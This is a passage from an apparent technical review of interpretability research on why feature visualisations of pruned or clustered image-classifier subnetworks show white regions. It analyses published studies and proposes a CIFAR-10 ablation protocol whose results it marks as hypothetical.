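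To test whether the result arises simply because optimised images look unusual, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with NINCO, a set of photographs of things that aren't in any ImageNet class. In most layers, activations for photographs of the same NINCO class were more similar to each other than activations for optimised images were to those for ordinary photographs. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore doesn't explain the result, although optimised images may be much more unusual than anything in NINCO.

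Their mathematical results concern what an observer can learn from a function's highest and lowest points alone. A two-pixel example illustrates the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂

Both functions are highest when the two pixels are white and lowest when they are black. If only the first pixel is white, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01, so the white image doesn't show which pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general and for convex functions, where saturation is certain. These are worst-case results, so they don't mean that every white region is misleading. In an experiment they cite, people used optimised images to predict which of two photographs would excite a unit more, and did better than chance.

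### Whether recognisable images are faithful

The results for VITAL support the view that better constraints make the images much easier to recognise, though not necessarily the view that these problems come from crude methods. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images received better ratings than those of the other methods. People who had to name the object in an image without any hint also came closer to the right answer with VITAL's images.

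But a recognisable image doesn't necessarily show what the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would activate the network much as a photograph does, and so pass their test, yet it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. A realistic image of an aeroplane against a white sky could mislead in the same way.

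VITAL's images also depend heavily on the choice of photographs. When Görgün, Schiele and Fischer added 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still recognised 99.9% of the images. The network's own recognition rate therefore didn't show that the images had become worse. White backgrounds could cause a similar problem, because if most reference photographs have one, VITAL will tend to reproduce it whether or not the network uses it. Weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the class should help. For the agaric mushroom, this weighting left mainly the cap. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer describe this as a trade-off, because the full object is easier for people to understand.

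Fel and colleagues' FlexiViT results show a similar trade-off. The stripped-down version of MACO reached a logit of 11.7, compared with 5.1 for the full version, but its images looked less like photographs. The higher logit doesn't make the stripped-down version more faithful, because the extra activation may come from patterns that never occur in photographs. Neither a natural appearance nor a high activation is enough to tell whether the network uses a white region.

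Asking people to predict the network's behaviour is a better test. Fel and colleagues showed 174 people pairs of copies of a photograph, each copy with a different part covered, and asked which one the network would favour. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high with MACO's images as with Fourier images when neither had a transparency map. Fourier images didn't help significantly more than no images. This is evidence that a better method can make images more informative.

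Whether the result extends to backgrounds is less clear. In a pilot version, one of the two covers often fell on the background, and people who saw no optimised images answered correctly 83% of the time. Fel and colleagues then moved the second cover to another object or another part of the same object. This made the task harder, but the study therefore didn't test whether people can learn from an optimised image how a network responds to a pale background.

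A smaller study of VITAL followed the same general procedure with 42 people. For class outputs, they answered correctly 100% of the time with VITAL, 93% with MACO and 90% with Fourier images. These differences are much smaller than those in CLIP's recognition rates. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer report no group without images, so it is hard to tell how much any of the methods helped. If the task was as easy as Fel and colleagues' pilot, people might have done nearly as well without the images.

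### Methods and subnetworks can interact

All of these comparisons used unpruned networks, and none varied the size or density of a cluster. They show that the method can strongly affect an image, but not whether it affects images of a small or sparse subnetwork more than images of an intact network.

MACO, for example, has no penalty, so a larger cluster couldn't whiten an image by outweighing one. If the limit on average brightness holds in the final image, a shared slight preference for brightness couldn't turn the whole image white either. An experiment could therefore find that, for the same neurons, cluster size affects whitening with Lucent's default settings but not with MACO.

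VITAL might have the opposite problem. Each channel it compares with the photographs restricts the image a little. A pruned channel has zero activation for every photograph and every optimised image, so it adds nothing to the loss. If that channel were the only one that distinguished a white sky from a light grey one, the loss would not penalise an overly white sky. VITAL's protection against white regions could therefore be weakest in the sparsest subnetworks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer suggest using VITAL to study the effects of pruning, but leave this to future work.

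## Experiments that change the subnetwork

If researchers keep the image method fixed and change only the subnetwork, any change in the white regions must come from the subnetwork. Hod and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues, and Hamblin and colleagues all compared subnetworks for other purposes, and none measured how white an image is. Their experiments still narrow down the possible causes, because each controls some relevant properties and lets others vary.

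| Comparison | Cluster size | Density | Class-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hod and colleagues: cluster against random group | Same | Full network for both | Measured |
| Golechha and colleagues: modules within a layer | Same | Not reported | Varies |
| Golechha and colleagues: circuits for different classes | Varies | Varies | One class each |
| Hamblin and colleagues: one filter, more or less pruning | Varies with density | Varies | None |
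| Hamblin and colleagues: one filter, different photographs | Not matched | Not matched | Varies |

### Clusters and random groups of the same size

Hod and colleagues adapted their clustering method from *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. In the weight-based version of the graph, the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them. For two channels it is the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel that joins them. The algorithm looks for k clusters that make the normalised cut small:

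n-cut = ½ Σ Wᵢ / Vᵢ, summed over the clusters

Wᵢ is the total weight of the links that leave cluster i, and Vᵢ is the total link weight at its neurons. A cluster with Vᵢ = 10 and Wᵢ = 2 adds 0.1 to the sum. An exact search would take far too long, so spectral clustering finds an approximate solution. It computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, uses them to give each neuron k coordinates, and groups neurons with similar coordinates.

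The resulting clusters differ in size, which is why each one needs its own 19 random controls from the same layer. Hod and colleagues rank each cluster among its controls. First place out of 20 gives a percentile p of 0.025, and last place gives 0.975. They combine the percentiles of a network's n clusters into a Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

If clusters were no different from random groups, F would average 0.98. A cluster in first place contributes 3.69 and one in last place 0.03, so a few top-ranked clusters can raise F even when most rank low. With three of ten clusters in first place and the other seven in last, F is 1.12. To describe the typical cluster, Hod and colleagues also average 2x/(x + μ), where x is the cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its controls. This effect measure is 1 if x equals μ and 1.33 if x is twice μ.

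They apply both statistics to four quantities. The accuracy drop is the overall loss of accuracy when they remove the cluster. The class range is the largest drop for any class minus the smallest, so if removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on trucks and 5 on cats, with the other classes in between, the range is 35. The visualisation score is the value of the objective that the optimised image reaches. The fourth quantity is the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, of the class probabilities that the whole network outputs for that image. With ten classes, H is 2.30 if the network gives them all equal probability, and 0.54 if one class gets 90% and the others share the rest equally.

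The networks were a fully connected network and a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, a VGG network for CIFAR-10, and three pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the range of the effect measure over four ways of clustering each network (by weights or correlations, across the whole network or layer by layer). Values above 1 mean clusters scored higher than their controls. For entropy, a value below 1 would suggest clusters are more class-specific than their controls.

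| Network | Accuracy drop | Visualisation score | Class range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.88–1.12 | 1.00–1.03 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.93–1.11 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.81–1.08 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.97–1.03 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.87–1.38 | 0.41–0.70 | 0.93–1.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06–1.21 | 1.04–1.08 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Not tested | 1.05–1.10 | Not tested | 1.00 |
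| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93–0.98 | Not tested | 0.96–0.98 | Not tested |

Clusters therefore tend to be coherent in that one image can excite many of their neurons at once. By the Fisher statistic, they did better than random groups on the visualisation score in 15 of 20 comparisons. However, they don't tend to be coherent by class. The two class tests, class range and entropy, were significant in only six of 40 comparisons, and the average effect for class range was below 1 in every network.

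A cluster that hardly matters to the network can't have a large class range, so the low ranges might just reflect small accuracy drops. This could explain the CIFAR-10 results but not those for VGG-16, where removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group and still spread the damage more evenly over the classes. The clearest exception to the overall pattern is the CIFAR-10 network clustered as a whole by its weights. Its clusters tended to rank above their controls on class range (F = 2.12), yet their average was far below the controls' mean (0.41). This could happen if a few random groups did enormous damage to some classes and pulled the controls' mean up. That network is probably the best place to look for class-specific clusters with this method.

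An image of one of these clusters therefore usually isn't an image of a class, so a pale class background is an unlikely explanation for any white in it. The controls also allow a comparison that no other study offers, because a cluster and its controls have the same size, come from the same layer and sit in the same unpruned network. If the cluster's image were much whiter than the controls' images, neither size nor sparsity could be responsible. Hod and colleagues printed examples of both kinds of image next to each other but gave no pixel statistics.

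They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with 8 and 12 clusters instead of 16, which makes the clusters larger on average. For clusters based on correlations, the visualisation measure hardly changed (1.33 to 1.38). For clusters from the network-wide weight graph, it fell from 1.01 with 8 clusters to 0.87 with 16. This is the closest they came to an experiment on cluster size, but the controls shrink along with the clusters. If size whitened the image of any group of neurons, random or not, comparing clusters with controls would not show the effect.

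### Neurons that duplicate each other

Some of the coherence might come from duplicate neurons, which compute nearly the same thing. A clustering algorithm will probably group them, and one image will excite them all. Duplicates matter for white regions because their gradients are nearly identical and add up, like those of the 25 aligned neurons in the earlier example.

Hod and colleagues argue that duplicates don't explain everything. Clusters based on correlations should group more duplicates together than clusters based on weights, but they weren't reliably more coherent. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout and weight decay, two techniques that encourage networks to spread information over many neurons, and report that clusters in these networks did better on many measures.

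The second argument relies on doubtful figures. For the networks trained without these techniques, the tables of accuracy tests and image tests contain the same numbers in every row, although they are supposed to report different experiments. At least one set is presumably a copying error. If the numbers do belong to the image tests, they count against the argument, because the effect for correlation-based clusters falls from 1.33–1.38 with the techniques to 1.03–1.05 without them. Most of the advantage of those clusters would then depend on training that encourages duplication.

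In a small illustration in the same paper, Hod and colleagues placed two half-width digits side by side and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum. Almost all the first-layer clusters were coherent in the sense that each responded mainly to one half of the image. They used correlations to make the pictures that show this, but in an optimised image of such a cluster, one half would presumably stay almost unchanged from the starting image. A large flat area can therefore come from what the cluster responds to, without any pruning, but it would be white only if the starting image or the display made it white.

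### White as a way to switch neurons off

The L1 objective rewards an image for switching neurons off as well as on, so a high visualisation score shows that the neurons in a cluster react to the same thing, but not that they all detect it. This suits Hod and colleagues, who expect negative values to carry information about a feature's absence, but it makes the image harder to interpret as a picture of what activates the cluster.

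The objective can also favour white, as a short derivation shows. Take a first-layer filter without a bias and a uniform grey start image, with black as zero. Let s be the sum of the filter's weights for one colour. The filter's total is half of s(red) + s(green) + s(blue), and the gradient of its absolute value for each colour is

sign(total) × s

If all three sums have the same sign, the total has that sign too, and every colour rises. This holds even when the sums are negative, because the two minus signs cancel. In that case, the white image suppresses the filter more than any other image does.

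With independent signs, a quarter of all filters turn the interior of the image white and none turn it black. With the ordinary activation as the objective, one filter in eight turned it white, so the L1 norm doubles the share. The L1 norm also gives every filter a slight average bias towards brightness, because the three gradients always sum to zero or more, and this bias adds up in a large cluster. As before, the effect mostly disappears if the program first subtracts the average brightness. Researchers would need to check the sign of each neuron before calling white regions in images made with this objective a detected feature.

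### Modules of equal size

Golechha and colleagues make their subnetworks equal in size. Their CIFAR-10 network has one convolutional layer with 16 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 64 neurons. They divide a 64-neuron layer into four blocks of 16 and train the network to increase clusterability, the share of total squared weight that lies inside the blocks, with a coefficient of λ = 20. If the image for one block were much whiter than the image for another, the number of neurons couldn't explain the difference. They published no optimised images, so whether this happens is unknown.

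The method might also separate size from density, which is hard in an ordinary network because isolating a small cluster cuts more of its incoming weight. The best figures for this come from Pythia-70m, a small language model fine-tuned for two passes over the data.

| Clusters | Clusterability before | Clusterability after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

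Before the training, isolating one of two clusters would remove about 40% of the squared weight coming into it on average, and isolating one of eight would remove 88%. After the training, the losses would be 2% and 5%. If an image classifier behaved the same way, a researcher could compare large and small clusters that had lost almost none of their incoming weight. But training a new network for each number of clusters would change more than cluster size.

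These image classifiers have another property that bears on white regions. According to the list of settings, they have no biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles every activation and every logit:

f(2x) = 2f(x)

If an image gives a truck logit of 2 and its brightest colour value is 0.5, doubling all its values gives a logit of 4 and a brightest value of 1. Scaling the image up always raises the logit, as long as the logit is positive and no value has reached the top of the range. If zero is black, scaling up brightens everything that isn't black. If zero is mid-grey, it increases contrast, making pale areas paler and dark areas darker. This holds for any cluster in such a network, whatever its size or density, so these networks are poorly suited to testing for an effect of sparsity alone.

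Golechha and colleagues also argue that modular layers are simpler, because they calculate that a modular layer has far fewer of the regions within which a ReLU network is linear. If so, gradient signs would stay constant over longer distances, and more pixels would saturate at white or black. But the calculation adds the numbers of on-off patterns in the separate modules, when it should multiply them because patterns from different modules can occur together. Two modules of two neurons each have four patterns apiece, so the layer can have up to 16, not eight. Four neurons in an ordinary layer have the same limit, so this argument gives no reason to expect more saturation.

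### How the claim about specialisation changed

With each version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues have drawn weaker claims from switching blocks on and off. In 2024, they reported that modular training gave the CIFAR-10 labels smaller, disjoint circuits. In the February 2025 version, they also presented it as a route to simpler and more interpretable networks. In the July 2025 version, they conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

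The change seems to have been prompted by a comparison with ordinary, non-modular networks, whose blocks also turn out to specialise by class. A module's ability to recognise trucks by itself is therefore evidence about that module, but not evidence that the special training produced the specialisation. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman reached a similar conclusion from small artificial networks, where a modular structure guaranteed specialised functions only at extreme levels of modularity.

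The language-model results in the July version are mixed. In one analysis of GPT-2, about 30% of test samples needed all four modules in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular one. In another, single modules of the modular GPT-2 failed on 80% of samples, more than in the ordinary model. Modular training of Gemma on chemistry questions produced no specialised clusters and lowered performance.

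For work on white regions, the revision means that a "truck module" can't be treated as a class-specific subnetwork just because of how it was trained. But if arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network already specialise, it may be possible to find equal-sized clusters for different classes without special training.

### Circuits under one per cent of the network

Golechha and colleagues extract circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes from an ordinary network and a modular one. All the circuits have an effective circuit size below about 1%, and those in the ordinary network have on average 61.25% more parameters than those in the modular one. The circuits are class-specific by construction, but their size and density vary from class to class.

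The paper argues that the difference in circuit size can't simply come from the weights that training pushed towards zero. It counts 1,024 connections between modules, or 0.37% of the model's 271,424 parameters. But a layer of 64 by 64 neurons in four equal blocks has 1,024 connections within blocks and 3,072 between them. More importantly, the number of connections should be compared with the size of the circuits, not the model. A circuit of 1% has about 2,700 parameters. If a class needs 1,000 parameters in the modular network and 1,613 in the ordinary one, the difference of 613 is well below 3,072, so the missing connections could account for all of it.

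Even a circuit this small is unlikely to leave most of the image disconnected, because of the model's architecture. About 97% of the parameters are in the layer that takes the convolutional output as input, and that output has 16 channels at 256 positions. Each pixel away from the border feeds four of those positions. Suppose a circuit keeps only 0.1% of the model's parameters, and that all of these roughly 270 weights are in this layer and spread at random. A pixel then has about 4.2 connections on average, and only about 1.4% of pixels have none. Real circuits may well concentrate their weights in a few places, which could leave larger areas disconnected, but a small effective circuit size doesn't by itself imply this.

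### Pruning a network around one filter

Pruning can vary density far more widely while the target stays the same. Hamblin and colleagues start from one filter and look for the few kernels that produce its activations. They never retrain the network, so whatever remains was already in it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run photographs through the network and add up the filter's absolute activations for each one.
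2. Score every kernel that can influence the filter by how much its removal would probably change that total.
3. Sort the kernels by score and keep a chosen share from the top.
4. Run the photographs again and correlate the filter's new activations with the old ones.

The scores differ in how they estimate a kernel's importance. ActGrad uses the kernel's activations, as described earlier, while SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient and averages the absolute values. A large weight therefore scores low if it hardly affects the filter. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.3. FORCE repeats the SNIP calculation over ten rounds of pruning, because a kernel's importance can change after other kernels are removed.

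Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 filters in each of several ImageNet classifiers at 13 densities, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels. (They call this share "sparsity".) The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, and all beat ranking by weight size. The most detailed results cover 896 filters from the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, including a version they trained to have many near-zero kernels. In that version, every filter kept a correlation above 0.99 as long as at least half the kernels remained. At densities of 20% and below, the filters differed more and more, though a few were well preserved even at 0.1%.

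The correlation is a lenient test. It ignores scale and offset, so a circuit whose response is always half the original filter's plus a constant still scores 1. Hamblin and colleagues also take its absolute value, so a circuit that responds most when the original filter responds least would score just as well. If the original filter prefers a dark patch, the reversed circuit's optimised image could show a white one. Nothing suggests that this is common, but a high score doesn't rule it out.

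The specially trained AlexNet of Hamblin and colleagues may also be the "Sparse AlexNet" that Anand and colleagues used but did not explain. Both groups used the same clustering algorithm, ActGrad score and software, and both studied a filter that responds to dogs and stripes. If it is the same network, many kernels in the "original" network behind the white spots had already been reduced to very little. Hamblin and colleagues count all the kernels in its first convolutional layer as still present, but only 58% of those in its last.

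### When a circuit loses its connection to the image

Hamblin and colleagues provide the best measurements of how pruning completely disconnects a target from the image. When they pruned the specially trained AlexNet with ActGrad, complete disconnection occurred only at the three lowest densities.

| Density | Circuits with no path from image to filter |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.1% | 80.7% |

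A disconnected filter has no gradient, so its "optimised" image is the same as the start image. Lucent can start from a near-grey image, in which case the result would be grey, not white. The subnetworks of Anand and colleagues apparently kept 3% to 7% of their weights, well above the densities at which whole circuits became disconnected here. They removed individual weights rather than kernels, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but complete disconnection seems a poor explanation for their white spots.

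Partial disconnection is harder to assess. Many of the pruned circuits contained kernels whose output went unused, so their useful density was lower than the nominal one. The method of ranking kernels also matters. At a density of 10%, ActGrad circuits kept almost every kernel in the first layer, but only 35% to 60% of them when Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores so that each layer had the same range. Two subnetworks with the same target and overall density can therefore differ greatly in how much colour and edge information they pass on from the image.

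Biases raise a similar problem, because a filter that loses all its kernels keeps its bias and sends the same signal to the next layer for every image. For their circuit diagrams, Hamblin and colleagues remove these biases too. Removing them changed the correlation only at densities below 10%, usually by little and sometimes for the better. But these correlations were measured on photographs, and an optimised image may push neurons much closer to the threshold where a constant signal determines whether they are active.

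### The same filter before and after pruning

Evidence on whether visualisations change as density falls comes only from individual examples. Hamblin and colleagues visualised the pruned circuits themselves, using Lucent's default settings throughout. One filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a circuit of 13 of them still produced activations highly correlated with the original ones. The image for the full network suggests that the filter responds to a complex pattern, while the image and diagram for the circuit suggest that it responds mainly to a magenta dot to the right of centre.

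Hamblin and colleagues' comparison is the closest published match to an experiment on sparsity, since the network, target and image method stay fixed while the density falls from 100% to 0.1%. Their circuit is at least 30 times sparser than those of Anand and colleagues, yet they describe a coloured dot and don't mention white regions. This is only weak evidence against extreme sparsity being enough to whiten an image in Lucent, because they chose this filter as an illustration, and most circuits at that density may not work at all. They also show images only at 100% and 0.1%, so readers can't tell whether the image changed gradually or at one particular density.

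In a different experiment, Hamblin and colleagues changed the photographs used for scoring. They studied another filter in the last convolutional layer of the specially trained AlexNet, which responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned one circuit to preserve the response to the terriers and another to preserve the response to the cylinders, at 70 densities from 50% down to 0.5%. They measured the average difference between activations before and after pruning, divided by the average activation before pruning. As they removed kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other group of photographs well before it lost its response to its own group. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers, and their optimised images looked clearly different. The same happened with a filter for monkey faces and written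 text.

As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder photographs, split them into random halves and pruned a circuit for each half. These two circuits responded similarly to both halves and shared most of their kernels. The separation between the terrier and cylinder circuits therefore came from the content of the photographs, not from pruning on a small set of them. This control serves the same purpose as comparing a group of neurons with a random group of the same size. If a terrier circuit produced white regions and mixed circuits of the same density didn't, sparsity alone could not be the cause. But no one has compared the images this way. The terrier and cylinder circuits also needn't have the same density, because their kernels were compared at the lowest density where each circuit still preserved its activations to within 15%.

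### Circuits for whole classes

Later work applies the same kind of pruning to class outputs, which is closer to isolating a class-specific subnetwork. Andrade (2025) scores AlexNet's connections by their estimated contribution to one category's output and removes the lowest-scoring ones until accuracy falls by a set amount. The resulting circuits were surprisingly sparse and worked largely as before on new photographs. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a closely related procedure that prunes a circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories to a specified density.

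The stopping rule would matter a great deal for interpreting white regions. If pruning stops at a fixed loss of accuracy, an easy class may end up with a much sparser circuit than a difficult one, so a whiter image could reflect either the class or the density. If pruning stops at a fixed density, differences in whiteness between classes can't come from the overall share of connections kept, but they could still come from which layers lost connections. Neither project appears to have published optimised images of its circuits at several densities, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 is known to have done so for a pruned image classifier.

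## Ablations that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by varying cluster size and density independently, adding controls, and measuring how white each image is. The proposed protocol below does this on CIFAR-10, with a network small enough for a laptop. Nobody appears to have run it, and all the results in it are hypothetical.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too heavily on intuitions about individual examples and should test clear, falsifiable hypotheses instead. For white regions, this means choosing the measure and writing down the predictions before making any images. The main measure here is the fraction of the raw image that is white, with a threshold of 0.95.

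### Cheap checks on existing images

Some causes can be ruled out without making new subnetworks. The quickest check is to compute the fraction of white pixels in the optimiser's raw output and compare it with the fraction in the published picture. If regions are white in the picture but not in the raw output, the display software caused them.

The next check is to repeat the optimisation from uniform black, grey and white images, and from about ten different noise images. For each colour value, the runs from white and black give a difference:

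d = (final value from the white start) − (final value from the black start)

If d is 0, the value ended in the same place both times. If d is 1, it may never have moved, or the optimisation may have two stable end points, one black and one white. The gradient can distinguish these cases. During each run, the program adds up the size of the gradient at every colour value over all steps:

G = Σ |∂A/∂x|

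Without the absolute value, a gradient of +1 at one step and −1 at the next would cancel. If G is zero, the objective never depended on that value during the run. *VITAL* already accumulates gradients in a similar way for its transparency maps, so little extra code is needed. Together with the raw values, G narrows down why a pixel looks white in an image that started grey.

| Raw value | G | Likely explanation |
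|---|---|---|
| White | Above zero | The objective pushed the value up |
| White | Zero | Blurring, a penalty or the Fourier parameterisation spread white from elsewhere |
| Grey | Zero | The optimisation never touched the value, and the display whitened it |
| Grey | Above zero | The gradient was weak or changed direction, and the display whitened the value |

If the objective was a sum and the program used a penalty, the researcher can replace the sum with the mean. Any white regions that then disappear were there because the sum was too large relative to the penalty.

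Varying the penalty strength λ gives a more precise test. In the earlier model with aligned gradients, a pixel's final value depends only on n/λ, so a cluster of 40 neurons at λ = 4 should produce as much white as a cluster of 10 at λ = 1. If the gradients have random signs, their total grows with √n, and λ = 2 should be enough for the larger cluster to match the smaller one. If the larger cluster stays whiter at λ = 4, or with no penalty on either cluster, something else must be contributing.

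### The network and its masks

The main experiment uses a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), hidden layers of 1,024 and 64 ReLU neurons, and ten class outputs. Such networks usually classify only somewhat more than half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but every pixel has its own weights, so the calculations about lost connections apply directly. The obvious follow-up would be a convolutional network, where shared weights should make lost connections almost irrelevant.

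The program subtracts 0.5 from every colour value, so mid-grey becomes zero. This removes the bias towards brightness that a mid-grey start can create. The network has bias terms but no batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages saved during training.

To choose first-layer neurons for a class's clusters, the researcher zeroes each neuron in turn and records the average absolute change in the class logit over photographs of all ten classes. The 256 neurons with the largest changes form a pool. The researcher draws smaller clusters at random from this pool, because taking only the top few would make small clusters stronger per neuron than large ones.

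Choosing the neurons that respond most selectively to the class would be simpler but probably worse. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett et al., 2018) found that removing selective neurons harmed the network no more than removing others. In CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between a channel's selectivity and its importance was negative (−0.43).

The masks then prune the weights from the pixels to the cluster. Each neuron in the cluster keeps the same share p of its incoming weights, those with the highest SNIP scores on photographs of the class, with ties broken at random. The program switches off all first-layer neurons outside the cluster and leaves the later layers intact. The objective is always the class logit.

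Four cluster sizes and four densities give 16 combinations. The table shows the average number of connections each colour value keeps, which is n times p.

| Neurons (n) | p = 1 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/16 | p = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 256 | 64 | 16 | 4 |

For ten classes and five networks trained from different random seeds, the design needs 16 × 10 × 5 = 800 masks. Optimising three images per mask, one each from a black, grey and white start, gives 2,400 images. At 512 steps per image, this comes to about 1.2 million gradient steps, which is manageable for such a small network. The optimiser changes the pixels directly, clips them, and uses no penalty or blurring.

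### Why both size and density have to vary

Suppose a researcher varies only the cluster size, at a density of 1/16, and finds that the white share rises from 20% with 16 neurons to 40% with 256. Either the extra neurons or the extra connections could be the cause, because each colour value now has 16 connections instead of one. A denser cluster of 16 neurons could also have 16 connections per colour value. Varying only the density has the same problem, because it also changes the number of connections.

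The four combinations on the diagonal of the table, from 4 neurons at p = 1 to 256 neurons at p = 1/64, solve this by keeping an average of four connections per colour value. With random masks, between 0% and 1.8% of colour values would lose every connection, so disconnection could hardly explain a large difference between the images. If all four combinations give the same white share, size and density matter only through the number of connections, or not at all. Otherwise, size or density matters in some other way.

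The diagonal alone isn't enough either, since a larger cluster on it is always sparser. All 16 combinations are needed to estimate the two effects separately. A simple model for this is

log(s / (1 − s)) = a + b·log₄(n) + c·log₄(p)

where s is the white share. Each step to a larger size adds b, and each step to a lower density subtracts c. An effect of connections alone gives b = c, an effect of size alone gives c = 0, and an effect of density alone gives b = 0. Moving one step down the diagonal changes the left-hand side by b − c.

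The model assumes that each effect always has the same direction, which may be false. With a white start image, the earlier calculations predict that the white share falls and then rises as connections increase. The three start images therefore need separate fits, and plotting all 16 averages should come before trusting any coefficient.

### Controls for neurons and weights

Replacing the selected neurons with the same number of random neurons from the same layer tests whether the white regions depend on choosing neurons for the class. The researcher prunes the random neurons' weights by the same score and makes the image with the same class logit. If the images are equally white, the choice of neurons doesn't explain the whiteness. A pale background typical of the class could still be the cause, because random neurons may also carry some information about it to the class logit.

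One ablation keeps the selected neurons but randomly selects which of their weights to keep, at the same density as the original mask. This separates the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of keeping particular ones. Hamblin and colleagues used random pruning as a baseline for how well the circuits preserved activations, but did not use it to compare images.

Masks with a balanced mix of weights that raise and lower the class logit test whether pruning removes inhibition. A weight counts as raising the logit if brightening its pixel raises the logit through that weight, which depends on the weight's sign and on how the neuron affects the logit. Suppose half of a neuron's 3,072 weights raise the logit, but 34 of the 48 that survive pruning do. The balanced mask instead keeps the 24 highest-scoring weights of each kind, so the density stays the same.

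A related control restores inhibitory weights to a mask that has lost them. Because this also adds connections, it should be compared with restoring the same number of excitatory weights of similar size. If only the inhibitory weights reduce the white share of the image, lost inhibition is a good explanation for the white regions. If both reduce it, the added connections alone may explain the reduction.

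### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

The neurons outside the cluster also need a replacement value. Zero is convenient, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits in language models, points out that it isn't inherently neutral for a network. Mean-ablation uses each neuron's average activation on photographs, which has the same effect as Hobson's bias correction. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), also about language models, zero-ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, while mean-ablation removes only the variation. The difference between the two results therefore reflects the effect of removing the average.

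Mean-ablation and zero-ablation produce different images only if the removed neurons' average contribution affects which later neurons are active. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron receives 0.2 from the cluster and has a bias of −0.4, and the removed neurons contributed 0.5 on average. Its total input is 0.3 with mean-ablation, so the gradient can pass through, but −0.2 with zero-ablation, which stops the gradient. The proposed network has two hidden layers because the two methods would give identical images with only one. They would then differ only by a constant added to the logit, which has no gradient.

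Mean-ablation also doesn't always disrupt a network less than zero-ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends mean-ablation because it keeps a language model closer to its usual activations. But Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing channels with their average activations reduced accuracy significantly more than setting them to zero. The combination of average activations may be one that no photograph produces.

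If the two methods disagree, there are other options. Resample ablation uses activations from another photograph, so it should be repeated with several photographs to check that the image doesn't depend on one of them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes replacing activations with the constants that keep the network's loss as low as possible. This could be a useful third measurement, although low loss on photographs doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour on optimised images.

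### Untrained and colour-inverted networks

Applying the method to an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much white it produces without learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of test for interpretability methods in general, comparing an explanation with those the same method produces for networks with random weights. If white regions appear as often in untrained networks as in trained ones, they are not evidence of learned features.

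Untrained weights may also be much smaller than trained ones, which changes the gradients and the balance between weights and biases. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer avoids this, because it keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* used 50 or 100 shuffled copies of a network as a comparison. If the shuffled networks give white images and the untrained ones don't, the distribution of weights is probably the cause.

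The researcher can also randomise one layer at a time. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses a test by Adebayo and others that does this from the deepest layer back towards the input, comparing the saliency map at each stage with the original. In a feature visualisation, a white region that remains after the output layer is randomised but disappears once the first layer is randomised would depend on the weights closest to the pixels, not on the class.

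The last control retrains the network on colour-inverted photographs, in which white becomes black. If the white regions come from what the network learned, they should turn black. If they stay white, the visualisation method or the display is the likely cause.

In the proposed network, however, retraining on inverted photographs can't show whether a pale background or lost inhibition causes the white regions. The program centres the colour values on zero, so inverting a photograph changes the sign of every input. Reversing the sign of every first-layer weight compensates exactly, and any set of random starting weights is as likely as the same set with those signs reversed. Retraining should therefore produce an equivalent network with reversed first-layer weights, and any cause that acts through the weights will produce black regions instead of white ones. The control is still a good check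 on the program, since the black share of the original network's visualisations should match the white share of the retrained network's when both start from grey. Without centred inputs, this symmetry no longer holds, and retraining can show whether the choice of zero favours white.

### Predictions for each cause

The table compares each test with the baseline run, which uses the selected neurons, scored masks and zero-ablation. The entries describe the white share from a grey start, except for untouched pixels, where they assume a white start. The penalty column assumes the researcher repeats the runs with a fixed penalty. All the entries come from the simple models in earlier sections, so a real network could deviate from them.

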